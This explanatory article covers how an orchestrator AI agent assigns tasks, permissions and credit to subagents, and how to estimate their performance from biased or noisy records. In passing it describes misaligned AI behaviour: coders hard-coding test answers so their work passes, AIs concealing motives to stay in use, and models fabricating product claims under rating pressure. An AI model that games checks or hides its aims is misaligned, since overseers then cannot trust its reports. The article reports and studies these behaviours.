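# How an orchestrator AI agent should assign work and credit to its subagents

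## What an orchestrator decides when it delegates

An orchestrator is an AI agent that divides a job, assigns the parts to other agents, called subagents, and combines or rejects what they return. An AI agent here is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can read files, run commands or search the web and then act on the results. Coding products have adopted this arrangement fastest. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows these products closely, noted in March that most of them supported it.

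An orchestrator is like a builder who hires subcontractors. It needs to choose them on the evidence of past work, limit what each may do unsupervised, and work out afterwards whose work was responsible for the result. Economists have long studied the human version of this problem, in which the person doing the work may want something different from the person who ordered it. AI subagents complicate the comparison because several may be copies of one model, and they may remember nothing of the last job and gain nothing from doing well.

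### One bug, from request to answer

Suppose a user complains to a coding agent that a phone number keeps coming back after they delete it from their settings and save. The agent acts as the orchestrator and has three subagents: a planner, a coder and a checker.

The planner may read the code but not change it. It finds that the save function skips empty fields, so a deleted number never reaches the database, and it returns a plan to save the empty fields too. The orchestrator passes the plan to the coder, which changes two lines and adds a test that deletes a number, saves and reloads. The checker then reads the change and runs the project's tests, which all pass. But the checker reports that the mobile app uses the same save function and sends a blank for every field the user has not touched, so the new code would erase those users' addresses. The coder narrows the fix to the settings page,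 the tests pass again, and the orchestrator tells the user that the number will now stay deleted.

The harness is the software around these agents that passes messages, grants permissions and runs tools. When the coder "edits a file", the model only produces text that requests the edit, and the harness carries it out or blocks it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that any test of an agent tests the harness and the model together. So the same model with different tools is effectively a different subagent, and its old results may not carry over.

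The trace is the full log of the run, including every message, tool result and assignment. What an agent reports in the trace can differ from the outcome. In an example from Anthropic, a flight-booking agent ends its trace by saying that it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. An orchestrator often has less than the full trace to work from, because a subagent typically returns only a summary of its work.

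A verifier is a test, program or agent that checks whether a subagent's output is correct. The phone-number job had two, the project's tests and the checker. Tests are easy to run and repeat, but they cover only the cases someone thought to include, and here the change passed them all even though it would have destroyed data. A checking agent can notice problems that no test covers, if it knows what to look for. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns that an agent told only to check that the output is good will approve whatever it receives.

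### Task, authority and credit

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that delegating means handing over authority and responsibility as well as dividing up a job. People often treat three decisions as one, though each rests on different evidence.

When an orchestrator assigns a task, it predicts which subagent will do it well at an acceptable cost. When it assigns authority, it decides what a subagent may change and whether others must act on the subagent's advice. That decision depends on how much damage a mistake could do and whether anyone could undo it. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email with sending one, and flagging a database entry with deleting the database. When the orchestrator assigns credit, it judges what part of the outcome to attribute to one subagent or one message. That depends on what the outcome would have been if only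 that subagent or message had been different.

The checker in the example deserves a good deal of credit. Without its warning, the coder's original change would have gone out and erased people's addresses. It may then seem natural to promote the checker and let it fix such problems itself, but this doesn't follow, and some made-up numbers show why. Say its warnings are right 60% of the time. A correct warning saves a day of repairs, 480 minutes, and a false one costs the coder 10 minutes of rereading. As advice, a warning is worth on average

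0.6 × 480 − 0.4 × 10 = 284 minutes.

Now let the checker rewrite the code whenever it sees a problem, with nobody reviewing the result. A correct intervention still saves 480 minutes, but a mistaken one breaks working code and costs two days, or 960 minutes. The average becomes

0.6 × 480 − 0.4 × 960 = −96 minutes.

The checker is as accurate as before, but its mistakes now do 96 times as much harm. The 60% may also overstate how well it would edit, since a record of good warnings about code is only weak evidence that it can write code well. And a checker that edits ends up checking its own work. An operator who worries that the coder will ignore good warnings can instead let the checker block a change until somebody answers its objection, without letting it edit files.

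A subagent can also need authority for work that earns it little credit. If the planner named the exact lines to change, the coder contributed little that another coder would not have, but it still needs permission to edit them. Credit for one task also doesn't determine who should get the next, since a planner that traced this fault quickly may be a poor choice for a bug in the payment system.

### How current products delegate

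According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the main agent in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, delegates a task when it matches a subagent's written description. Separate settings determine each subagent's tools, permissions and model, so choosing a subagent is already separate from deciding what it may do. Two of the built-in subagents, Explore and Plan, cannot use the tools that write or edit files. Anthropic suggests the same limit for a subagent that reviews documentation, which only needs to read and search. It is easy to make such limits too loose. One sample subagent in the documentation has no writing or editing tools but can still use the command line, where a shell command can overwrite a file unless a permission rule or a sandbox (a walled-off environment) stops it.

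OpenAI's *Subagents*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Codex, gives an example close to the phone-number bug. When a settings window fails to save, a read-only mapper traces the code, a debugger reproduces the fault in a browser, and a fixer makes the smallest change that works. Each of the three runs on a different model. By default, Codex keeps at most six agent threads open at once, and its subagents cannot start subagents of their own. According to the documentation, Codex starts subagents only when the user asks, but users have since built looser arrangements. *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory* (Groth, 2026) describes one that became possible in the summer, when Codex threads became able to start and message other threads. Each project has one orchestrator, which builds nothing itself and opens a new thread for each piece of work.

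In these products the orchestrator chooses largely by descriptions and instructions that a person wrote. An orchestrator can also learn to delegate. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveyed public material up to May 2026 and found the clearest case in Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Its developers trained the orchestrator itself, which could create a subagent as one of its actions, and reported runs with up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) had predicted this shift away from roles that engineers fix in advance. Delegation, learned or not, may not justify the extra tokens (the units of text that models process) it uses. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* puts the usual figure at 3 to 10 times what a single agent would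 use.

### Three kinds of team

A team may consist of copies of one model. In Claude Code, for example, a user-defined subagent runs by default on the same model as the conversation that started it. A planner, coder and checker on the same model differ only in their instructions, their tools and what they have read so far, so an orchestrator that prefers one to another is choosing between set-ups. Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents on the same model started building a game at the same moment, and 18 of them created a code branch with the same name. A checker on the coder's model may miss the same errors as the coder, so its approval is weaker evidence than an independent reviewer's.

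One operator may also combine different models. *Orchestrate Your Coding Agents with Bitrig* (Macomber, 2026) gives the example of Claude asking Codex to generate images. The models have different abilities, so the orchestrator can learn more from their past results. The operator still runs the harness, sets the permissions and can keep whatever traces the harness records.

The orchestrator loses much of that control when outsiders own the agents. It may see only what the agent returns and what its owner claims about it, and the owner can replace the model behind a familiar name without telling anyone. Tomašev and colleagues think that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but expect this to change once agents act for different people and organisations whose aims the orchestrator does not know. People usually deal with this problem through reputation, a summary of an agent's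 record that others use to decide whether to give it work. But Anthropic observes that agents currently enter the market "with no reputation to lose". A single job can mix all three arrangements, for example by using two copies of one model for planning and coding and an outside specialist for security.

### How a score can change a subagent's behaviour

An orchestrator, or the people who run it, may keep a performance record for each subagent, containing the results of its past tasks and what is known about those tasks. Computing a score from this record does not itself affect the subagent, but the score can shape behaviour through four channels.

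One is training. In reinforcement learning, a model's policy is its rule for choosing what to do, which gives each possible action a probability. The reward is a number that training assigns to the result, and an action's advantage is how much better it did than expected at that point. Suppose the coder gets a reward of 1 when its fix passes the tests and 0 when it fails, and it usually passes 70% of the time. A pass then has an advantage of 1 − 0.7 = +0.3, and a failure has an advantage of 0 − 0.7 = −0.7. Training makes the choices behind a pass somewhat more likely and those behind a failure somewhat less likely. If the coder passed by writing the expected answers straight into the program, that choice gets the +0.3 too. This can happen even if the coder doesn't want the reward. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, training strengthens whatever patterns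 inside the model led to the rewarded actions, and a desire for reward is only one possible pattern.

Selection can favour lenient checkers without any training. If an operator writes ten sets of instructions for the checker and keeps the three whose verdicts the coder disputes least, lenient instructions will tend to survive, even though no checker tried to please anyone. A more capable model might try. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes an AI that wants reward from one that wants developers to choose it for use, even if that means less reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes a test that would tell them apart, in which developers credibly offer a high reward for harmful behaviour. The reward-seeker accepts, though it knows that developers will then try to train the tendency away. The AI that wants to stay in use declines so that its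 motives stay hidden.

If an agent's owner earns a fee for each assignment, the owner has a reason to make the agent look good, whether by improving it or by rewriting its instructions so that it promises more. The owner has this incentive even if the agent doesn't know about the fee.

Finally, the orchestrator can tell a subagent its score during the task. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated market where language models wrote product listings and saw their own star ratings. Under competitive pressure, the models invented product features in 63 to 80% of listings, despite an instruction to be honest. They did this much less when false claims reduced their sales, but explaining the rules to them was not enough. A short note prompted the models to reason about correcting themselves. It appeared only after a model's rating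 had fallen, and it reminded the model to watch its rating and sales and to reconsider what might have hurt them.

Even then, the agent needs a reason to care about the number. In the experiments of *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), that reason comes from the instructions, which tell every agent to be self-interested, rational and far-sighted. *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) proposes giving more work to agents with better ratings, and infers that rational agents will behave well to get it. That holds only if the agent, or somebody who controls it, wants the work.

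Which channels are open depends on the team:

| Team | Training reward | Selection | Money for an owner | Agent sees its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | Only if someone trains on these runs | Yes, among instructions and tools | No separate owners to pay | Only if the harness shows it |
| Different models, one operator | Only for models that someone trains on these runs | Yes, among models and set-ups | Indirectly, where developers charge for use | Only if the harness shows it |
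| Outsiders' agents | If the owner chooses, out of the orchestrator's sight | Yes, by owners and by customers | Yes | If the owner or the orchestrator shows it |

The indirect entry under money refers to the company that sells access to the model. It earns more when orchestrators pick its model, which gives it a reason to make the next version attractive to them. The copy that is fixing the bug today gets none of the benefit.

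For many subagents in use now, all four channels may be closed. Suppose nobody is training the model behind a planner, coder and checker on these jobs. Each subagent starts afresh, sees no score and stops once it returns its result. No owner collects a fee, and the operator does not use the scores to decide which versions to keep. These subagents have no motive to game the measurement, but they can still mislead the orchestrator. A coder that learned to hard-code test answers in earlier training may well do it again here, and a lenient checker may look more reliable than it is. These faults don't adapt to the measurement, so an operator who finds one and corrects the measurement can expect the correction to hold. Once a channel opens, the subagents or their owners may adapt to the corrected measure as well.

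## What a performance record shows

A subagent's score can be misleading even if the subagent gains nothing from it. The orchestrator uses past results to predict what share of all tasks of a given kind the subagent would solve, in its current harness, if it received every one of them. But the record covers only the tasks it did receive, as some verifier scored them at the time. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "trust calibration" for matching trust in an agent to the agent's real ability.

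### How past assignments bias a record

Suppose an orchestrator has given 100 tasks to each of two coders, A and B.

| Coder | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81 of 90 (90%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 84 of 100 (84%) |
| B | 19 of 20 (95%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 51 of 100 (51%) |

B has a higher success rate than A on both easy and hard tasks, but A's overall rate is far higher because B was given a larger share of the hard ones. This is confounding, because a task's difficulty affected both which coder got it and whether the work succeeded. The orchestrator may have had a good reason for the split, such as noticing early on that B coped better with hard tasks. But the more hard tasks it sends to B, the lower B's overall rate falls. If the orchestrator then goes by the overall rates, it will give the next hard task to A, which solves 30% of hard tasks, instead of B, which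 solves 40%. Neither coder chose its tasks here, but an agent that can turn down hard tasks could produce a record like A's on purpose.

Real records have the same imbalance in a milder form. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) studied 7,156 pull requests (proposed code changes) that five coding agents made to public projects. Project maintainers accepted 82.1% of the documentation changes but only 66.1% of the new features, and the agents did different mixes of this work. Overall, maintainers accepted 77.9% of Codex's changes and 61.6% of Devin's. Devin was ahead on changes to tests, 64.7% to 59.6%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Codex was far ahead on bug fixes, 83.0% to 45.6%. The overall ranking mostly holds up here, but it would be a weak basis for deciding which agent should write tests.

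### Correcting for the assignments

The simplest correction is to stratify, which here means comparing the coders separately on easy and hard tasks. If the orchestrator needs a single figure, it can apply each coder's rates to the same mix of work. Together A and B had 110 easy tasks and 90 hard ones, which gives

A: (110 × 0.90 + 90 × 0.30) / 200 = 63%

B: (110 × 0.95 + 90 × 0.40) / 200 = 70%.

Reweighting gives the same figures by dividing each result by the chance that the task would go to that coder. A received 10 of the 90 hard tasks, so each one counts as nine. It received 90 of the 110 easy tasks, so each one counts as 110/90, or about 1.2. A's 81 easy successes then count as 99 and its 3 hard ones as 27, for a total of 126 out of 200, again 63%. This method is useful when many things influenced the assignment, provided the harness logged the probabilities. But the estimate becomes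 noisy, since one more lucky success on a hard task would raise A's figure by 4.5 percentage points. And if A had never received a hard task, no weighting could show how well it does on them.

*Causal LLM Routing* (Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis, 2025) combines reweighting with a prediction of each model's result on each task. Where the model did the task, the method divides the prediction's error (the actual result minus the prediction) by the chance of that assignment and adds this to the prediction. Suppose someone predicts that A solves 50% of hard tasks, which is far too high. The 80 hard tasks that went to B count as 0.5 each. A's three successes count as 0.5 + 0.5 × 9 = 5 each, and its seven failures as 0.5 − 0.5 × 9 = −4 each. The sum is 40 + 15 − 28 = 27 out of 90, which brings the estimate back to 30%. Statisticians call the method doubly robust because it works if either the predictions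 or the assignment probabilities are right.

To test such corrections, Tsiourvas and colleagues took 44,241 prompts that 13 models had all answered and kept only one answer to each, favouring answers from models that had done well on that prompt. A router, a program that picks a model for each prompt, scored 66.9 when trained on these data without correcting for the bias. A simple correction raised the score to 83.3, and their best method raised it to 85.0. A router trained on every answer scored 86.0.

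All these corrections require a record of whatever guided the assignments. If the orchestrator tends to send vaguely worded tasks to B and nobody logs the vagueness, stratifying by difficulty will still underrate B. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the prompt and logged context are enough. Random assignment avoids the problem because the choice doesn't depend on anything about the task. An orchestrator could send one task in ten to a coder picked at random and compare the coders on those tasks alone. The drawback is that the weaker coder would sometimes get a hard task. *MTRouter* (2026), which picks a model for each turn of a long task, gathered part of its training data with a router that chose uniformly at random.

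### Results that nobody has

Each task normally yields a result only for the subagent that did it. *RouterWorld* (2026) tests routers under this restriction. In one of its settings, the router learns in rounds, and its choices in one round determine which results it can learn from in the next.

An early error in a success rate can then become permanent. Suppose a new coder would solve 80% of its tasks but fails the first two, which has a 4% chance. An orchestrator that always picks the subagent with the highest success rate will never use that coder again, so its recorded rate stays at 0%. An overrated coder keeps getting work, and its rate comes down. The errors that last therefore tend to be underestimates of subagents the orchestrator has stopped using, unless it deliberately tries them again.

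A record can also lack results for work that a subagent did. Pinna and colleagues counted only pull requests that maintainers had closed and that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on. These conditions and a licensing requirement cut the sample from 33,596 pull requests to 7,156. If maintainers tend to leave weak changes open instead of rejecting them, the acceptance rates are too high.

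### Small records and pooling

A coder that has solved its only task has a success rate of 100%, and a coder that has solved 9 of 10 has a rate of 90%. The Beta-Bernoulli method allows for the difference in evidence. It treats each task as a trial that succeeds with an unknown probability, and it describes what the orchestrator believes about that probability with a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. After k successes in n tasks, the estimate is

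(a + k) / (a + b + n).

The parameters a and b act like counts of imaginary earlier successes and failures. Setting both to 1 gives the uniform prior, which treats every success rate as equally likely. The coder with 9 successes in 10 tasks then has an estimated success rate of 10/12 = 0.83, and the coder with 1 success in 1 task has 2/3 = 0.67. The 95% range is 0.59 to 0.98 for the first coder and 0.16 to 0.99 for the second, and the second still has a 29% chance of being the better coder.

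A uniform prior gives a coder with no record an expected success rate of 50%. An operator whose coders usually succeed about 80% of the time might start from a = 8 and b = 2 instead. The estimates then become 0.85 and 0.82, and the long record is hardly an advantage.

The more narrowly an orchestrator defines a kind of task, the fewer results it has for each kind. Pooling adds evidence from similar tasks. Suppose a planner has solved 40 of 50 bugs in website code and failed the only bug it has had in the payment system. With a uniform prior, its estimated success rate on payment bugs is 1/3 = 0.33 from the payment record alone and 41/53 = 0.77 if the two records are combined. Partial pooling falls in between. If each website result counts for a tenth of a payment result, the website record adds 4 successes and 1 failure to the prior, and the estimate after the payment failure is 5/8 = 0.63.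 If the planner solves 6 of its first 20 payment bugs, the estimate falls to 11/27 = 0.41, because the payment results now outweigh the website results. The one-tenth weight is a guess here, but with records for many subagents, a statistical model can estimate how well success at one kind of work predicts success at another.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measures how much more reliable a ranking is when its evidence comes from varied tasks. It defines reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between the things ranked rather than from test conditions. For ranking models on varied agent work, it projects a reliability of 0.44 when all the test tasks come from one benchmark and 0.75 when the same number come from nine. A hundred results on one kind of task are therefore much weaker evidence of a subagent's general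 ability than a hundred varied ones.

Some systems instead keep a single running number for each agent. In *DRF* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2025), agents score one another's solutions, and an agent's reputation rises when its score reaches a threshold and falls when it doesn't. The number doesn't distinguish between kinds of work, so B would lose reputation on its hard tasks unless somebody lowered the threshold for them. The formula for the fall also looks like a mistake. Lou and colleagues say they intend worse work to lower reputation more, but the formula multiplies the agent's reputation by its score and by a penalty rate, so worse work lowers it less. With a reputation of 0.8 and a penalty rate of 0.5, an agent loses 0.20 for a near miss that scores 0.5 and only 0.04 for a useless answer that scores 0.1.

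### When the verifier is wrong

So far every recorded success has been a real one. But verifiers pass some bad work and reject some good work. If a subagent's true success rate is p, and the verifier passes a share s of its correct work and a share f of its incorrect work, then the record will show a pass rate of about

p × s + (1 − p) × f.

Take two coders, C and D. C's fixes are correct 70% of the time and D's 65%. The project's tests pass every correct fix. They also pass 20% of C's wrong fixes and 60% of D's, because D tends to repair only the case in the bug report, which is the case the tests cover. The recorded rates are

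C: 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 76%

D: 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.60 = 86%.

D now leads by 10 points, though it is actually 5 points worse. If the tests had passed 20% of each coder's wrong fixes, D would have scored 72% and the other coder 76%, which is the right order. False passes can reverse a ranking when they favour one subagent, so a verifier's overall accuracy isn't enough to tell whether the ranking is right.

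If someone has checked a sample of the work by hand, the orchestrator can invert the formula to estimate p as (recorded rate − f) / (s − f). With each subagent's own false-pass rate, this gives 70% for C and 65% for D. Using one false-pass rate for every subagent requires less hand-checking, but it can make the comparison worse. With the average rate of 40%, the corrected figures are 60% for C and 77% for D, which widens D's false lead from 10 points to 17. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns against this shortcut and gives a real case. Two AI judges marking biology answers were much worse at telling right from wrong for one model's answers than for the other's, and a shared correction put the wrong model ahead with high confidence.

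Test suites have the same weakness. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems with tests that decide whether an agent has solved each one. In *SWE-ABS* (2026), Yu, Cao and colleagues had language models write plausible but wrong solutions, then added tests that caught them. The 30 leading agents had produced 11,041 solutions that passed the original tests, and the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of these, or about 20%. In one task, the code had to convert a password to text, but the original test tried only passwords that were already text, and 25 faulty solutions passed. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth. The second-place agent lost only 12 points and moved into first. *UTBoost* (2025) had found far fewer faults in the same benchmark, so the number of known false passes depends on how thoroughly researchers have checked.

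Random assignment doesn't help with any of this, since a verifier that favours D will favour it on randomly chosen tasks too. *Which LLM for Which Work?* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) shows that removing only the assignment bias can make choices worse. It uses a log of recommended videos as a stand-in for a log of AI work, with clicks as the recorded score and likes as what the operator really wants. Choices based on the raw log got 1.76 fewer likes per thousand requests than the best possible choices. After a perfect correction for past assignments, the gap rose to 2.01, because the assignment bias had partly offset the bias from scoring by clicks.

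### Changes under the same name

A subagent's performance record can go out of date when its settings or instructions change, even if the underlying model doesn't. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code complained for six weeks that its work had got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the decline to three overlapping product changes and reports that the model weights stayed the same. One change, on 4 March, reduced how much the model reasons by default. Another, on 16 April, added an instruction to be less wordy, which in combination with other prompt changes hurt the quality of its code until Anthropic withdrew it four days later. Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation, and its own tests didn't reproduce the problem. Such declines are hard to detect in small samples. An orchestrator needs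 about 200 tasks from before a change and 200 from after to detect a fall in success from 90% to 80% with reasonable confidence.

Outside providers may also make unannounced changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) queried 189 model services hourly for more than four months and tracked the probabilities each model gave to its next word or word fragment. It found 37 suspected changes across 29 of the services. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that most checking methods look for providers swapping in a different model, but a service can also drift while the provider still considers it the same model.

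An operator that controls the harness can store the model version, prompt, tools and settings with each result, and notice when any of them changes. It then has to decide how much weight to give the old results. Suppose a coder solved 90 of 100 tasks before a change of prompt and 4 of 10 since. With a uniform prior, the estimated success rate is 0.85 if the operator keeps all the results, 0.42 if it discards the old ones, and 0.64 if it counts each old result as a tenth of a new one. The right weight depends on how much such changes usually affect performance. To account for unannounced changes, the operator can give all results less weight as they age, or rerun a fixed set of tasks from time to time.

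### Model, prompt or combination

A record filed under the model's name alone would have mixed results from before and after the Claude Code changes. Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AORCHESTRA*, describe a subagent as a combination of four things: an instruction, a context (the earlier findings it gets to see), a set of tools and a model. In their system, AOrchestra, the orchestrator fills in all four afresh for each part of a job. They ran three models in several harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and recorded the percentage solved at the first attempt:

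| Harness | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 64 | 48 | 63 |
| OpenHands | 48 | 60 | 68 |
| Mini-SWE | 56 | 84 | 44 |
| Claude Code | 22 | not tested | 25 |
| AOrchestra | 82 | 76 | 70 |

With 100 tasks, a gap of a few points could be chance, but DeepSeek beat Haiku by 40 points in Mini-SWE and lost to it by 15 in ReAct. A record from either harness would have misled an orchestrator choosing a model for the other. Context may matter too. On 50 research questions from the GAIA benchmark, with the same model, tools and system prompt, subagents scored 86% with only their instruction, 84% with everything the orchestrator had seen, and 96% with a selection of it. The best score is only five or six questions ahead of the others, so this result is suggestive at best.

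Hardy and colleagues found the same dependence across nine benchmarks. Rankings of specific model-harness pairs had a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99, but rankings of models meant to hold in any harness had a reliability of only 0.15 to 0.84. More tasks could raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10, because they don't average out differences in how well each model fits a harness. For example, if models' lasting differences have a variance of 1 and the fit between model and harness adds a variance of 0.5, even infinitely many tasks in one harness give a reliability of only 1 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67. Testing in five harnesses divides the 0.5 by five and raises the limit to 0.91.

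*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that the choice of model moved average scores 5.2 times as much as the choice of harness, which seems to conflict with this. But its analysis gives each harness one fixed effect, the same for every model, so it cannot detect that a harness suits DeepSeek and not Haiku. The result is good evidence that a better harness won't turn a weak model into a strong one. It is less informative about models of similar strength, which an orchestrator often has to choose between.

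The record therefore applies to the combination, but a subagent created for a single task may have a combination that has never run before. In that case, the orchestrator has to estimate its performance from the records of related subagents, much as the planner's website results helped to predict its payment work. Suppose the model solves 70% of tasks in this harness, and the orchestrator counts that as 7 successes and 3 failures. Earlier subagents with the same model and tools and a similar instruction solved 18 of 20 tasks. The estimate for the new subagent is then (7 + 18) / (10 + 20), or about 83%.

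A subagent's record also depends on the orchestrator's skill, because the orchestrator supplies the instruction and context. Ruan and colleagues tested different orchestrators on GAIA while keeping Gemini 3 Flash as the subagent model. The team answered 57% of the questions with a small model, Qwen3-8B, as orchestrator, 68% after the researchers trained that model to delegate, and 80% with Gemini 3 Flash as orchestrator. An operator who kept only the subagents' names and results might conclude that the subagents had improved. The harness has to save the instruction and context with each result so that the operator can tell whether the orchestrator made the difference.

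## Choosing a subagent when cost and success are uncertain

Even a perfectly accurate success rate is not enough to choose a subagent. A coder that solves 90% of tasks may be a worse choice than one that solves 60%, if it costs much more and the task isn't worth much. The standard rule is to pick the option with the highest expected value:

value of a solved task × chance of success − cost.

Value and cost must be in the same unit, such as dollars. If the cost varies between runs, the orchestrator can use the average. It estimates the chance of success from the performance record, after any correction for how past tasks were assigned.

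### Two subagents, four plans

Suppose a solved task is worth 10 and an unsolved one is worth nothing. Subagent H succeeds 90% of the time at a cost of 3, and subagent L succeeds 60% of the time at a cost of 1.

H alone: 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6

L alone: 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5

H is the better choice here. H costs 2 more than L and is 30 percentage points more likely to succeed, so it is the better choice only for tasks worth more than 2 / 0.3, or about 6.7.

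The orchestrator could also run both at once and keep whichever result is right. If their failures are independent, both fail on 0.1 × 0.4 = 4% of tasks:

Both at once: 0.96 × 10 − 4 = 5.6

This is worse than using H alone, because running L costs 1 and raises the chance of success by only 6 percentage points, which is worth 0.6. Adding L would be worthwhile only for tasks worth more than about 17.

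A better plan is escalation, in which L goes first and H gets the task only if a check finds that L failed. H then runs on 40% of tasks:

L first, then H: 0.96 × 10 − (1 + 0.4 × 3) = 7.4

That figure leaves out the cost of checking. Escalation remains better than using H alone as long as checking L's work costs less than 1.4 per task. Escalation also takes longer whenever L fails, so running both at once can make sense for a valuable task with a tight deadline. Arize's *How cheap models changed multi-agent economics* gives an early example of escalation, FrugalGPT, a 2023 system that tried cheap models first and called GPT-4 only when confidence in their answers was low.

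Escalation depends on the check catching L's wrong work. If the check passes 20% of that work, those tasks never reach H, and the expected value falls from 7.4 to 6.9. If it passes more than 58%, using H alone is better even when checking is free. In these figures, a wrong result is worth zero. If wrong results that pass the check also do damage, the check has to be stricter.

### When subagents fail on the same tasks

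The 96% above holds only if H succeeds as often on the tasks L fails as on other tasks. It usually won't, because a task that one model fails is likely to be hard for another. In the extreme case, H solves every task that L solves, so running both solves only the 90% of tasks that H solves alone.

| Plan | Independent failures | H solves everything L solves |
|---|---|---|
| H alone | 6 | 6 |
| L alone | 5 | 5 |
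| Both at once | 5.6 | 5 |
| L first, H after a failed check | 7.4 | 6.8 |

Running both at once now wastes the whole cost of L. Escalation loses less, because most of its benefit comes from not running H on the 60% of tasks that L can do. But the orchestrator can now spend at most 0.8 per task on checking, down from 1.4.

The orchestrator needs to know H's success rate on tasks that L has failed. This rate is 90% if their failures are independent and (90 − 60) / 40 = 75% if H solves everything L solves. The orchestrator can't tell which is closer to the truth from H's and L's separate success rates, but it will learn this by escalating, because each escalation tests H on a task L failed. It should record these results separately from H's other results, because the tasks may be harder than H's other work.

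Correlated failures are most worrying when the subagents are copies of one model. Two copies of L running at once would be worth 0.84 × 10 − 2 = 6.4 if they failed independently, but only 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4 if they always failed together. The second copy is worth running only if it solves more than 25% of the tasks the first one fails. A retry after a failed check costs 1, so it needs only a 10% chance of success to be worthwhile.

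Anthropic's August 2026 experiments give reason to expect a lot of overlap. Besides the 18 agents that chose the same branch name, several agents in a fiction workshop, across several runs, titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", though nobody had suggested a subject. When Anthropic asked a group of agents each to build something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer (a program that renders images by simulating light) or a compiler that could compile itself. Agents with similar projects also ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to one another. Most of these cases are shared choices, so they don't show how often two copies would fail to fix the same bug. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different contexts and won't all run on the same model. An operator who wants a useful second attempt should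 therefore change the model, or at least what the second copy reads.

### Other ways to weigh cost against success

In *A guide to the anatomy of effective commerce agents*, Shazal and Koen (2026) advise developers to measure cost per completed task instead of cost per model call. This is clearly better than comparing prices. Arize reports a Databricks test in which Claude Opus 4.8 cost about 1.7 times as much per token as Claude Sonnet 5, but Sonnet used 1.9 times as many tokens. Sonnet therefore cost more per task ($2.09 against $1.94), and it also completed fewer tasks (81% against 87%).

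But cost per completed task can also mislead. L costs 1 / 0.6 = 1.67 per solved task and H costs 3 / 0.9 = 3.33, which makes L look twice as good. The measure leaves out the loss from the four tasks in ten that L fails to solve. It is appropriate only if someone can keep rerunning those tasks until they succeed, but L's second attempt may fail for the same reason as its first.

*When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) also divides by cost, after multiplying an agent's chance of success on the current kind of task by its average chance over all kinds. With only one kind of task, H scores 0.9 × 0.9 / 3 = 0.27 and L scores 0.6 × 0.6 / 1 = 0.36. The score leaves out the value of a solved task, so L ranks higher even if that value is a million.

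Including the average over all kinds of task can also make the formula favour an agent that is less likely to solve the current task. Suppose two kinds are equally common and two agents cost the same. A specialist that solves 90% of the current kind and 10% of the other scores 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, while a generalist that solves 70% of both scores 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The formula favours the generalist, even though the orchestrator could use the specialist for this task and pick another agent for the next one.

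Bhatt and colleagues also prove that choosing carefully helps only if the agents differ in performance or cost. They measure the possible gain by dividing the best achievable success rate by the rate from choosing at random, which is easy to beat. If agent A solves 90% of tasks and agent B solves 50%, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.7 = 1.29, but the operator could get the whole gain by always using A. The best single agent is a harder baseline. Arize cites a 2026 benchmark, LLMRouterBench, in which several of ten methods for picking a model failed to reliably beat the best single model.

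### Trying a new subagent

To find out whether it has underrated a subagent, an orchestrator has to explore by giving a task to one that doesn't currently look best. Statisticians study the trade-off between exploring and using the apparent best as the multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts.

One solution is to add a bonus for uncertainty to each success rate and pick the highest total, which is known as an upper confidence bound. In a common version, the bonus is

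√(2 ln t / n),

where n is the number of tasks this subagent has done, t is the number that all of them have done, and ln is the natural logarithm. The bonus shrinks as a subagent's record grows. Suppose a known coder has solved 70 of 100 tasks, which gives it a total of about 0.70 + 0.30 = 1.00. A new coder that has failed its first five tasks has a success rate of 0 but a bonus of 1.36, so it gets the next task too. It would have to fail ten in a row before the known coder got another turn. That is a lot of failures to pay for, and this version makes most sense when there are thousands of tasks to come.

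With Thompson sampling, the orchestrator explores less persistently. It draws a random success rate for each subagent from the distribution that describes its current beliefs, then picks the subagent with the highest draw. If the known coder's rate is exactly 70% and the new one has a uniform prior, the new coder has a 30% chance of getting the first task. Its chance of getting the next task falls to 9% after one failure or rises to 51% after one success.

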